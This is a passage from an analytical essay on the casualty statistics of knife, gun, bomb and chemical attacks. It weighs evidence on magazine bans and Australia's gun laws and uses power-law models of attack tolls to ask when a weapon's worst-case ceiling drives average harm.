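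Sources disagree on how much shootings and stabbings differ in casualties. Haghani (2024), in *Epidemiology of mass stabbings in Australia and worldwide*, cites Silva for the claim that the two produce "surprisingly similar" numbers. But the summary of *Advancing Understanding of Global Mass Murder* (2026), apparently the research Haghani meant, lists the number of casualties among the significant differences. Haghani's reading would fit Sandy Hook and Chenpeng if "casualties" meant the dead and injured together, since 27 and 24 are similar. Silva's death counts leave little doubt that the worst public shootings kill more people than nearly all public stabbings.

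### Blades in many hands

Knife attacks usually have few victims, but the worst can kill hundreds of people. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* (Alruqi, 2026) covers 2,616 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2020 in which the main weapon was a knife, machete, axe or other blade. The median attack had one victim, dead or wounded, and about 61% had one or two. The worst, a massacre at Mai Kadra in Ethiopia in 2020, killed 766 people.

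The largest toll for knives in the MIPT table is 107. Alruqi lists eleven attacks with higher tolls from before Clauset and colleagues took their data, including one in Rwanda in 1997 with 498 dead and wounded. Some may be missing from the table because the sources differ on what counts as a knife or as terrorism. The main reason is probably that MIPT's records before 1998 mostly covered international attacks, not attacks on villagers by their own countrymen.

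Blades are even over-represented among the deadliest attacks. They were the main weapon in fewer than 2% of all attacks up to 2019, but Alruqi's list has eight blade attacks from those years that killed more than 100 people each. If all eight are among the 149 high-fatality attacks that Tin and Hertelendy's team identified, blades account for about 5% of that group.

Alruqi also reports that attacks with edged weapons killed 2.45 people for each person they wounded (about 71% of recorded victims died), compared with 1.76 for firearms (64%) and 0.38 for explosives (28%). In US hospitals, about 1% of people assaulted with sharp objects die, so the figure for edged weapons can't be a measure of how deadly knife wounds are.

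Several factors raise the ratio. A quarter of the attacks were assassinations and a fifth were kidnappings, and kidnappers killed 5.5 people for each one they wounded. Minor political stabbings are less likely to appear in the news reports that researchers use to build the database. Some massacres are also recorded with hundreds of deaths and no wounded, which may mean that nobody counted the wounded. Alruqi accepts that missing data could bias the ratio in either direction.

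The ratio also varies a great deal within the data. The last column is calculated from Alruqi's totals.

| Attacks with edged weapons | Attacks | Killed | Wounded | Killed per person wounded | Killed per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete data | 2,476 | 8,690 | 3,550 | 2.45 | 3.5 |
| Without attacks that killed 50 or more | 2,457 | 6,627 | 2,917 | 2.27 | 2.7 |
| Without Sub-Saharan Africa and Algeria | 1,803 | 2,907 | 2,106 | 1.38 | 1.6 |
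| Lone attackers | 109 | 113 | 336 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Groups | 2,367 | 8,577 | 3,214 | 2.67 | 3.6 |

Alruqi left out Sub-Saharan Africa and Algeria to see how much the ratio depended on massacres during civil conflicts, including the war in Algeria and violence in Rwanda. The ratio fell to 1.38. Alruqi stresses that it stayed above 1, so attackers still killed more people than they wounded. But 1.38 is below the 1.76 for firearms, so the finding that blades are more lethal than guns no longer holds. This doesn't show that guns are more lethal, because the firearm figure still includes those regions and might also fall without them.

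Removing only the deadliest massacres barely changed the ratio of killed to wounded, so a few extreme events can't explain it. In Sub-Saharan Africa and Algeria combined, attackers with blades killed about four people for each one they wounded, and smaller attacks there must have followed much the same pattern.

### The number of attackers

Lone attackers hurt about 4.1 people per attack and groups about 5.0, but the groups killed three and a half times as many. The 109 lone attackers killed 113 people in total, and nine single attacks on Alruqi's list each killed more than that.

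The gap in lethality can't all be credited to the number of attackers. Three-quarters of the lone attacks took place in Western Europe or North America, where ambulances and hospitals are usually close, and most happened after 2013. The "groups" category covers every attack not marked as the work of a lone individual, and the perpetrators of nearly a third of all the attacks are unknown. Comparing attacks from the same years narrows the gap. Between 2014 and 2020, the ratio for groups was at most about 1.8, still more than five times the ratio for lone attackers.

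In the 2014 attack on the railway station in Kunming, China, several attackers with knives killed 33 people and wounded 143. That toll is far higher than lone attackers usually cause, but the ratio of killed to wounded, 0.23, was lower than theirs. Having more attackers seems to have raised the number of people hurt without making each wound more likely to kill.

In the civil-war massacres, both numbers were high. The database doesn't record whether victims could get away, but this seems to matter a lot, since kidnappings, where the victims are already in the attackers' power, have the highest ratio of any common type of attack. A villager surrounded at night by dozens of armed men is in a similar position. A knife's main limitation is that it can hurt only one person at a time, within arm's reach. This protects a crowd from a single attacker, because most people can run, but it protects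 them much less when there are many attackers and nowhere to go.

The true maximum for blades is higher than any death toll on Alruqi's list. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people, many of them with machetes. The database covers only violence by non-state actors, and the Rwandan state helped to organise the genocide. Alruqi links many of the worst events to the genocide, but the two Rwandan attacks on the list date from 1997.

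If "the most capable attackers" can mean any number of people, then almost every weapon has an enormous method ceiling, and we can no longer use ceilings to distinguish a knife from a bomb. A ceiling is informative only if we specify the number of attackers and the kind of target.

The death toll also depends on the response. In Bogen and Jones's data, 17.5% of the casualties of terrorist gun attacks in Israel died, compared with 51.2% elsewhere. They think Israel's emergency medical system is a likely reason, though attackers there may also have chosen different targets, and the Israeli figures may include more people with slight injuries. Haghani credits bystanders at the 2024 Sydney shopping centre stabbings with saving lives by slowing the attacker, guiding people to safety and treating the wounded.

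The claim that the method limits the toll is therefore most convincing when other conditions are held fixed. When one person attacks strangers in a public place, evidence from both Silva and Chicago indicates that a gun raises the likely toll well above a knife's. When an armed group attacks people who can't escape, the choice between guns and blades may matter much less. These conditions matter for the Tokyo attack too. Aum Shinrikyo was an organisation that released sarin on several trains at once, so neither 234 nor 5,012 is an estimate of what one person could do with a chemical weapon.

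## Do limits on a weapon's capacity reduce deaths?

Some laws limit how many times a gun can fire before its user has to reload. At least 14 US states and Washington, D.C., ban large-capacity magazines, according to CBS News. A magazine holds a gun's ammunition, and these laws usually treat more than ten rounds as large. The limit makes little difference to an ordinary shooting because few attackers fire more than ten shots. It matters mainly when someone tries to shoot many people, so a magazine ban is about as close as any real policy comes to targeting the worst-case death toll without affecting the typical one.

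Bans on large-capacity magazines are meant to make gunmen reload more often. People nearby can do little to protect themselves while a gunman is firing, but they can run, hide or fight back when he stops to reload, so more pauses should mean fewer people wounded. Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019), in *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017*, add that people hit by several bullets are more likely to die than people hit by one. Two studies they cite found a difference in death rates of more than 60%. A limit could therefore reduce both the number of people wounded and the share of them who die.

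### Deadlier magazines or deadlier attackers?

Klarevas and colleagues looked for every US shooting between 1990 and 2017 in which at least six victims died, and found 69. Attackers used large magazines in 44 and didn't in 16, and the researchers couldn't tell for the other nine. An average of 11.8 people died in the shootings with large magazines, 62% more than the average of 7.3 in those without.

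The medians are much closer, at 8 and 7. Most of the gap between the averages comes from the six deadliest attacks, which had at least 23 deaths each and all involved large magazines. Without those six, the average for large magazines falls to 8.1. So if magazine size matters, it seems to matter mostly in the worst attacks. Supporters of the bans would expect this, but it also means that the 62% depends on very few events. Large magazines were so common in these shootings that, even if they had no effect on the toll, there would be about a one in seven chance that all six of the deadliest involved them.

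On the other hand, the six-death threshold probably hides part of any real effect. If a small magazine kept a gunman from killing more than five people, the attack isn't in the data.

Everytown Research's *assault weapons and high capacity magazines*, from a group that campaigns for gun control, reports a larger gap for 2016–2025. It finds that mass shootings with an assault weapon or a large magazine left four times as many people shot as those with neither. (Assault weapons, in US law, are mostly semi-automatic guns with certain listed features, such as a protruding pistol grip. A semi-automatic gun loads the next round by itself but fires only once per pull of the trigger.)

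Neither comparison can separate the effect of the magazine from that of the person using it. Gary Kleck objects to comparisons of guns with knives on the grounds that the people who most want to kill tend to pick the deadlier weapon. His objection is stronger here, because public massacres usually involve more planning than bar fights. Klarevas and colleagues accept that perpetrators probably choose these magazines deliberately.

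The criminologist Christopher Koper (2020), in *Assessing the Potential to Reduce Deaths and Injuries From Mass Shootings*, estimated that magazine restrictions could reduce deaths in mass shootings by 11–15% and the number of people shot by a quarter, and described these figures as likely upper bounds. A cruder calculation from Klarevas's data gives a larger effect. If the 44 attacks with large magazines had killed as many people on average as the 16 without, total deaths across all 69 attacks would have been 29% lower. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because it attributes the whole gap to the magazines, including any part that comes from the attackers' determination.

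Kleck doubts that pauses to reload reduce casualties. In *Large-Capacity Magazines and the Casualty Counts in Mass Shootings* (2016), he examined 23 American attacks from 1994 to 2013 in which gunmen with large magazines shot more than six people. In every case the gunman had several guns or magazines, so he could have kept firing without a large magazine. Kleck found only one case in which bystanders may have stopped a gunman as he tried to reload. He also argued that most of these attackers fired too slowly for reloading to delay them. If he is right, banning large magazines would not lower the worst-case death toll from an attacker who brings several guns or magazines.

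His count of interventions is weaker evidence than it looks. Reporters will mention somebody who tackled a gunman, but they may well leave out people who escaped through a door during a pause, since they aren't casualties. The point about spare guns and magazines is harder to answer. It shows that a ban wouldn't stop these attackers from firing as many shots, so the case for bans depends entirely on what people manage to do in a few seconds, which nobody seems to have measured well.

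*Policy Solutions to Address Mass Shootings* (Rocque, Duwe and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kleck also says mass shooters rarely use large magazines. This may conflict with Klarevas's 44 cases out of 69 only because the two sides are counting different things. The Gun Violence Archive, for example, includes any incident in which at least four people are shot. It lists 2,957 mass shootings between 2013 and 2020, with an average of 1.1 deaths. Large magazines could easily be rare in a list like that and common among attacks that kill six or more.

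### States with and without bans

Comparing laws avoids part of the selection problem, because a ban applies to the most determined attackers as well as to everyone else. Klarevas and colleagues compared shootings in states with a ban in force and states without one. These are their annual rates per billion residents for shootings with at least six deaths:

| | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Shootings with large magazines | 8.1 | 2.5 |
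| Shootings without large magazines | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| All shootings, including unknown cases | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Deaths in all shootings | 127.4 | 41.6 |

In the second row, attacks without large magazines were equally common in states with and without bans. If states with bans were just less violent, they should have had fewer of these attacks too. There is also no sign that attackers who couldn't get a large magazine went on to kill six people with a small one. But each figure in that row comes from only eight shootings, and 10 of the 18 attackers in ban states whose magazines are known used large ones despite the bans.

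The timing of the shootings fits less well with the idea that the bans work. A federal law banned large magazines nationwide from September 1994 to September 2004, so every state counts as a ban state for that decade. The law let people keep magazines made before it began, so its effect should have grown as those wore out or broke. Yet the federal ban's good record comes mostly from its early years, when its effect should have been weakest. The list has no shootings from the start of the ban until April 1999, then 12 in the ban's last five and a half years, six of them with large magazines.

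Only state bans applied from 2005 to 2017. States with bans had eight of these shootings in that time; at the other states' rate, they would have had about 14. The gap is sizeable, but a few more or fewer attacks would change it a lot.

Klarevas and colleagues then ran regressions that adjusted for lasting differences between states, a rising national trend and ten other factors, such as income and gun ownership. They found significantly fewer shootings and deaths where a ban applied. Bans may reduce both, but the size of the estimated effect is hard to believe. Their main estimate for deaths implies that a ban prevents 97% of them, although the raw death rate in ban states was only 67% lower. The researchers warn that their small sample may have exaggerated the effect. When they estimated the effects of federal and state bans separately, the results for state bans were significant only for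 attacks with large magazines.

The effects of gun laws are generally hard to measure. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, explain that with only 50 states and very rare outcomes, a study can easily miss a real effect, exaggerate it or get its direction wrong. States also tend to pass several gun laws within a few years, which makes it hard to attribute a change to any one of them.

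### Fewer attacks or fewer victims?

A ban could shorten Klarevas's list by preventing some attacks altogether or by keeping the death toll of others below six. Rocque and colleagues tried to separate these effects using 155 public shootings from 1976 to 2018, each with at least four deaths. They used one model to estimate whether a state had such a shooting in a given year, and another to estimate the number of victims when it did.

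States with magazine bans had 38% fewer deaths and 77% fewer wounded per shooting, but no detectable difference in how often shootings happened. States that required a permit to buy a gun had 60% lower odds of a shooting, with no detectable difference in the number of victims. Assault-weapon bans showed no effect on either the frequency of shootings or the number of victims.

This is what the theory predicts, since a smaller magazine doesn't give anyone a reason to call off an attack but may limit how many people they can shoot. The figures again look too high. The shootings in the study killed about seven people on average, and a 38% reduction would leave 4.3, barely above the study's minimum of four. The 2017 Las Vegas shooting probably raised the figure for the wounded a lot, because the gunman wounded more than 400 people in a state without a ban. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction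 in deaths is 12% to 57%, and the lower end seems more plausible.

*Public Mass Shootings*, by Lundberg, Fox and colleagues, examines only the federal ban. They extended the trend from before 1995 and estimated that the ban prevented up to five public mass shootings. Such shootings were more frequent during the ban (34 in ten years) than before it (55 in 29 years), but the model shows a benefit because the number had been rising and then stopped. With no unaffected states to compare against, the estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier rise would have continued. The researchers also used five-year averages, so neighbouring data points share most of their data, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

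### What RAND concluded

RAND (2026) released the fifth and last edition of its gun-policy research review in January 2026, covering 18 types of policy and drawing on 207 studies. NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) quotes the review's main findings on magazine and assault-weapon bans. The reviewers found "limited evidence that bans on high-capacity magazines reduce mass shootings and fatalities". They found the evidence inconclusive on whether assault-weapon bans affect those outcomes, and on whether either kind of ban affects total homicides or gun homicides.

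NRA-ILA presents all this as proof that the bans have no demonstrated benefit, which ignores that RAND's first verdict, "limited", is a rating in favour of an effect, though the weakest one. "Inconclusive" also doesn't mean "ineffective". RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) says that policies without good evidence "might well be quite effective". NRA-ILA also quotes the criminologist James Alan Fox, who wrote in 2012 that mass killers will find the means regardless of the law. Fox later co-wrote both Rocque's study and Lundberg's.

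Even if magazine bans work, their effect would probably not be detectable in total homicides. The 69 shootings on Klarevas's list killed about 25 people a year, out of roughly 20,000 gun homicides a year in the United States. A law that prevented all 25 deaths would lower the total by about an eighth of 1%, and homicides rise and fall by much more than that for other reasons. In 2004, a federally funded evaluation led by Koper concluded that renewing the federal ban would have effects on gun violence "perhaps too small for reliable measurement". This is consistent with his later estimate that magazine limits could prevent up to 15% of deaths in mass shootings.

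So a policy aimed at lowering the worst-case death toll can work without noticeably changing the yearly totals, because it saves few lives compared with the number who die in ordinary shootings. A policy that reduced gun homicides by 1% would save 200 people a year, eight times as many as die annually in all the attacks on Klarevas's list. In its last review, RAND reported increased confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce gun homicides. Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths should probably put those laws ahead of magazine bans, unless they thought future massacres could be far worse than past ones.

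### Australia after 1996

Australia changed its laws much more drastically. In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within months, Australian governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns for most owners. They also bought back about 650,000 guns and tightened licensing and registration. Because so much changed at once, nobody can isolate the effect of limiting how fast an attacker can shoot, but there are now three decades of results.

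Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones counted 13 shootings with at least five deaths in Australia in the 18 years up to 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016 (*Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia*, 2016). At the old rate, there would have been about 14 in the second period. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the dispute is mostly about whether the old rate would have continued without the new gun laws.

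Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker (2011), in *Mass Shootings in Australia and New Zealand*, argued that Australia's gun ban might not explain its years without a mass shooting, because New Zealand also went more than a decade without one after 1997 and hadn't banned the same guns. The comparison was never strong, because New Zealand has about a fifth of Australia's population and long gaps are more likely in a small country. It became weaker in 2019, when a gunman with semi-automatic weapons killed 51 people in Christchurch.

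As in the United States, the effect on total deaths is much less clear. Chapman and his co-authors found that gun deaths fell faster after 1996, but suicides and homicides without guns fell even more. They concluded that they couldn't attribute the fall in gun deaths to the laws.

By Chapman's definition, Australia's period without a mass shooting ended in 2018, when a man shot dead six members of his family at Osmington in Western Australia. In April 2024 a lone attacker with a knife killed six people at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney, enough deaths to meet Chapman's definition if he had used a gun. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach. One of them had a gun licence and owned his weapons legally.

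Bondi Beach was Australia's deadliest shooting since Port Arthur, and it shows that attackers can still kill many people with guns that the 1996 laws allowed. But Australia had only two shootings with five or more deaths in the 29 years from 1997 to 2025, compared with 13 in the previous 18 years. The two gunmen at Bondi Beach also killed fewer than half as many people as the one gunman at Port Arthur. The laws may have lowered the maximum number of people a gunman could kill with a legal gun, but many other differences between the two attacks could also explain the gap.

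## When does the ceiling matter more than the typical attack?

Magazine limits can barely change the yearly number of gun deaths, because massacres cause so few of them. With other methods, the worst attacks may cause most of the harm, and raising or lowering the ceiling then changes the average toll a great deal. The share of harm from the worst attacks depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as their tolls rise.

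### How quickly large attacks become rare

Researchers often describe that decline with a power law:

p(x) ∝ x^(−a)

Here x is the toll, p(x) is the relative frequency of attacks with that toll, ∝ means "is proportional to", and the exponent *a* sets how steeply the frequency falls. If *a* is 2, doubling the toll makes attacks a quarter as common, whether the toll rises from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. With a smaller exponent, the frequency falls more slowly and the tail is heavier.

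Clauset and colleagues, whose 2007 study compared tolls by weapon, use the heights of Americans to show how a power law differs from a bell curve. If heights followed a power law with roughly the real average, that average would describe almost nobody. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

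Now suppose that tolls follow a power law from 1 death up to a ceiling H, and that no attack goes beyond it. Weighting each toll by its frequency gives the mean toll per attack:

mean = [(a − 1)/(2 − a)] × [H^(2−a) − 1] / [1 − H^(1−a)]

| Exponent | Ceiling | Median toll | Mean toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 |

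With an exponent of 2.5, raising the ceiling a hundredfold adds about a tenth to the mean, which stays at or below 3 however high the ceiling is. With an exponent of 1.5, the same change multiplies the mean by ten but barely changes the median. At the higher ceiling, about 2% of attacks then kill 1,000 people or more, and they cause about 69% of all deaths. With an exponent of 2.5, only about one attack in 33,000 is that deadly, and such attacks cause about 2% of deaths.

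The difference depends on whether large attacks become rare faster than they become deadly. An attack that kills 10,000 people does 100 times the harm of one that kills 100. With an exponent of 2.5 and no ceiling, attacks that kill at least 10,000 are 1,000 times rarer than those that kill at least 100, so larger attacks add less and less to the mean. With an exponent of 1.5, they are only ten times rarer, so larger attacks add more and more. At exactly 2, the two effects cancel, and each tenfold range of tolls (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) contributes the same number of deaths. The formula doesn't work at an exponent of 2, but a simpler one gives a mean that rises only from 4.7 to 9.2 as the ceiling goes from 100 to 10,000.

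The ceiling largely determines average harm when the power-law exponent is below 2 and hardly affects it when the exponent is well above 2. The argument from the ceiling holds only if a few very large attacks account for most of the total harm, which happens under a power law only at low exponents.

### Exponents for real weapons

Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to the tolls for each weapon, counting both dead and injured. They fitted only the upper part of each curve, starting from the toll that gave the best match. The last column below gives the formula's result for a hundredfold rise in the ceiling, from 100 to 10,000 times that starting toll.

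| Weapon | Exponent (standard error) | Attacks in the fit | Starting toll | Mean multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 2.6 (0.2) | 52 | 3 | 1.06 |
| Explosives | 2.52 (0.07) | 412 | 49 | 1.09 |
| Firearms | 2.37 (0.05) | 744 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Fire | 1.9 (0.1) | 85 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chemical or biological | 1.5 (0.2) | 19 | 1 | 10 |

Taken at face value, the table implies that ceilings matter little for knives, bombs and guns, and a lot for fire and for chemical or biological weapons. But the figure for explosives covers only the 8% of bombings that killed or injured at least 49 people, so it doesn't describe an ordinary bombing.

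The exponents are also less stable than their standard errors suggest. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young fitted an earlier version of the same database and got 2.3 for knives, 2.38 for explosives, 2.17 for firearms, 1.74 for fire and 1.8 for chemical or biological weapons. The later firearm estimate was 2.37, partly because that fit started at a toll of 5 instead of 3. The increase of 0.2 is four times the larger of the two estimates' standard errors. With an exponent of 2.17, the hundredfold rise in the ceiling increases the mean by 45%, compared with 18% at 2.37.

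The exponent also isn't a fixed property of a weapon. For all weapons together, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.02 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, almost exactly on the dividing line, and 2.51 elsewhere. Attacks in OECD countries were rarer but more often severe. Clauset's group suggests that technology or politics might explain the difference, but doesn't claim to know.

The lowest exponent in the table, 1.5, matters most to the argument but is estimated from just 19 attacks. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a guide to fitting these curves, suggests at least 50 observations for a reliable exponent and warns that with small samples a power law can seem to fit data that follow some other curve. Two standard errors either side of 1.5 gives a range from 1.1 to 1.9. The hundredfold rise in the ceiling multiplies the mean by about 39 if the exponent is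 1.1 and by 2.5 if it is 1.9.

The inflated toll for the Tokyo sarin attack has little effect on the fit, which depends on the logarithms of the tolls and so reduces the influence of a single huge value. Using the corrected toll raises the exponent by only about 0.05, although it lowers the mean a great deal. A harder problem is that 19 attacks contain almost no information about the far end of the curve. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed curves, nobody can reliably estimate the average of the worst cases when those cases are much rarer than one in n, where n is the number of observations. With 19 attacks, we might learn something about the worst one in ten, but not about the worst one in a thousand, where a high ceiling would matter.

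The category also combines poisons with disease agents, which presumably have very different ceilings. The best guess from these data is that the exponent is below 2 and the ceiling matters, but how much it matters is unknown.

### Help that changes the whole curve

In the formula, the ceiling changes and the exponent stays fixed. Real help for attackers would probably change more than the ceiling. It may make moderately large attacks more common, make failures rarer, or bring in people who would never have attacked otherwise.

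A small change in the exponent can affect the mean death toll more than a huge change in the ceiling. With an exponent of 2.5, raising the ceiling from 10,000 to a million adds less than 0.03 deaths to the mean. Lowering the exponent from 2.5 to 2.4, with the ceiling still at 10,000, adds 0.44. If we judged help to attackers by the ceiling alone, we would wrongly rank the first change as more harmful than the second.

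But new attacks may not follow the old curve. Suppose that help lets one attacker in a thousand kill 10,000 people and makes no difference to the other 999. The mean rises from 3 to about 13, even though the exponent fitted to past attacks was safely above 2. The main weakness in using exponents to dismiss the ceiling is that they are fitted to what attackers did with the skills and help they had, and better help may change the pattern.

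Some evidence suggests that extra capability mostly makes attacks more frequent. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) studied nearly 400 groups between 1968 and 2008. Groups attacked more often as they grew and gained experience, but their attacks didn't become deadlier, and very large attacks were as likely to come from small groups as from large ones. If outside help works like extra members and practice, it should raise the number of attacks and leave the distribution of deaths per attack roughly unchanged. But it may not work that way, because outside help could supply a technical skill that a group lacks and might not gain even by doubling in size.

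### Why the record is not the ceiling

The observed maximum has the advantage of being an actual count, but it is an imperfect substitute for the ceiling because it depends partly on how many attacks there have been. Clauset and Young remark that each type of weapon has a distinct cutoff, and differences in the number of attacks explain part of that pattern.

In a power law without a ceiling, the share of attacks with a toll of at least x is (x/m)^(1−a), where m is the starting toll. Among n attacks, about one should reach the toll for which this share equals 1/n. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of the mathematics, uses this shortcut to estimate the largest event:

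largest toll ≈ m × n^(1/(a−1))

| | Attacks in the fit | Typical largest toll | Recorded largest toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 52 | 35 | 107 |
| Firearms, if there had been only 52 | 52 | 89 | |
| Firearms | 744 | 620 | 1,058 |

With 52 attacks each, the typical record for firearms is two and a half times the record for knives. The other 692 firearm attacks then multiply it by seven. So a good part of the recorded gap reflects how often attackers used guns, not what a gun can do that a knife can't. (Both real records are higher than the estimates, but not oddly so. If the fitted curves are right, the chance of a record at least that high was about one in six for knives and two in five for firearms.)

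The number of attacks matters even more when the tail is heavy. With an exponent of 1.5 and a starting toll of 1, the typical record grows with the square of the number of attacks. Ten times as many attacks with the same weapon would therefore raise the typical record a hundredfold, from about 360 for 19 attacks to about 36,000 for 190.

None of these calculations includes a ceiling. The record after 52 knife attacks would probably be the same whether the worst possible attack killed 10,000 people or a million. An observed maximum shows that the ceiling is at least that high. It helps locate the ceiling only if attackers have made so many attempts that some should have gone well past the record, and none did.

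### How surprising was 11 September?

In the data that Clauset and Young used, no attack before 1998 killed more than 329 people. Anyone who treated that record as the ceiling would have set it about eight times too low, because attackers killed 2,749 people in New York on 11 September 2001. The gap is smaller in the Global Terrorism Database, which includes a massacre that Clauset and Young's data omit. In that attack, in April 1994, 1,180 Tutsi refugees were reported killed in Rwanda.

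In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether an attack as large as 11 September was an outlier. They measured size by deaths alone, using 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. In their simplest calculation, the power-law exponent for attacks that killed at least ten people is about 2.4, so the chance that any one of these attacks kills 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. There were 994 such attacks, so the chance of at least one on the scale of 11 September was about 32%.

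Their full method allows for uncertainty about the curve. They removed the New York attack from the data, so the largest attack left was a bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. Then they drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. They repeated this with two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which eventually fall faster than any power law.

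| Curve | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting toll estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard conclude that 11 September was not a statistical outlier, and all four rows support that conclusion. The attack was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest in their data, yet it fits the pattern of the smaller ones. The data can't settle which curve is right, although the 2007 study had claimed to rule out the log-normal. Estimates from the extended curves differ by a factor of three at 2,749 deaths, and the gap would be wider at higher tolls.

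Even the data from before 1998, in which the deadliest attack killed 329 people, give a probability of about 48% for a 40-year period. The fitted curve would have been a much better warning than the record was. However, Clauset and Woodard built their model knowing what had happened, and the pre-1998 data mostly cover international attacks, which have heavier tails.

The calculation also shows the danger of extrapolating from ordinary attacks. If the power law with an exponent of 2.4 starts at one death instead of ten, the estimate drops to 18%. That curve implies that 4% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, but 7.5% did.

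Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance that at least one attack with each type of weapon would kill 2,749 or more people. It was 37% for explosives, 14% for fire, 12% for firearms, 2% for chemical or biological weapons and 1% for knives. Chemical and biological weapons have the heaviest tail, but attackers used them so seldom that explosives were far more likely to cause that many deaths in an attack. The exact figures are unreliable because the intervals are very wide (17–77% for explosives and 0–9% for chemical or biological weapons). It is safer to conclude that a low exponent makes the ceiling important for the average attack with a method, but the number of attacks still matters for the total.

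The forecasts also depend mostly on how often attacks occur. Using the same curve for death tolls in both cases, Clauset and Woodard gave a 19–46% chance of another attack on that scale from 2012 to 2021 if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and a 4–12% chance if they fell to 400 a year.

All this assumes that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging process. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduces the published responses to the paper, notes that discussants questioned this assumption and the modelling of rare events. One response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), raises the problem of predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard write that it "would be foolish to believe" the assumption in a strong sense. They defend it as an approximation for the whole world over decades,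 but it would be a poor one for a method attackers had only just learned to use.

### Averages with a distant ceiling

A power law without a ceiling assigns some probability to every toll, including tolls above the world's population. When the exponent is 2 or less, those impossible events make the theoretical mean infinite. Any real set of attacks has a finite average, but that average never stabilizes as more attacks are added, because eventually a new one is far larger than all the earlier ones. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes the same problem in finance, where the average loss in the worst cases, a standard measure of risk, can be infinite.

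Cirillo and Taleb (2015) proposed a way round this for wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and scaled the tolls to today's population. The fitted exponent was between 1.6 and 1.7, which implies an infinite mean. But no war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite.

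Their method converts each toll y into a stand-in value z that has no upper limit:

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

L is the smallest toll they count and H is the world population, 7.2 billion at the time. The conversion barely changes tolls far below H. A war with 73 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, gets a stand-in value of about 73.4 million. The stand-in value rises steeply as the toll approaches H, and it would be infinite for a war that killed everyone. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stand-in values, for which the usual statistical tools work, then convert the curve back to real tolls and calculate the mean. They call the result the "shadow mean" because nobody can see it directly in the data.

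For wars with at least 145,000 deaths (scaled to today's population), the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean is between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average. The record looks milder than the underlying risk because no recorded war came near the ceiling. Raising the ceiling, H, from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean by about 9%, so a small error in H changes it little, but a tenfold error would matter much more.

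*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) argues that the method is better than cutting the curve off at H because it avoids an abrupt drop. The paper also claims that a hard cutoff gives a higher mean. Taleb and Cirillo, who invented the method, later applied it to epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), and the physicist Álvaro Corral criticized it in detail.

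*Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) recalculates the mean toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion gives 26.5 million deaths, while a hard cutoff at the world population gives 18.3 million. Cirillo and Taleb had claimed that the cutoff would give the higher mean. Corral seems to be right, since the formula for the mean given earlier also produces about 18 million. On an uncapped curve, about one in 700 of these epidemics would kill more people than exist. The conversion moves those epidemics to just below the ceiling, which raises the mean because it predicts far more near-extinctions than a hard cutoff does.

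Corral tried other ways of bending the curve near its end and got means from 2.7 to 29.9 million, compared with a recorded average of 14 million. The curves differ mainly at tolls above about a billion, and a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including even one that large. Corral's earlier *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) found that a curve without a power-law tail fits the record just as well. Corral thinks it is pointless to calculate the mean because the answer depends on the analyst's choice of curve.

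That may be too pessimistic for someone who only needs to know whether the recorded average is probably too low, but the problem is serious for attack methods. Cirillo and Taleb know that H can't exceed the world population, whereas nobody knows the ceiling for most weapons. The ceiling matters most when the exponent is low, and a low exponent also makes the average hardest to estimate from past events.

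### Frequency and toll on one chart

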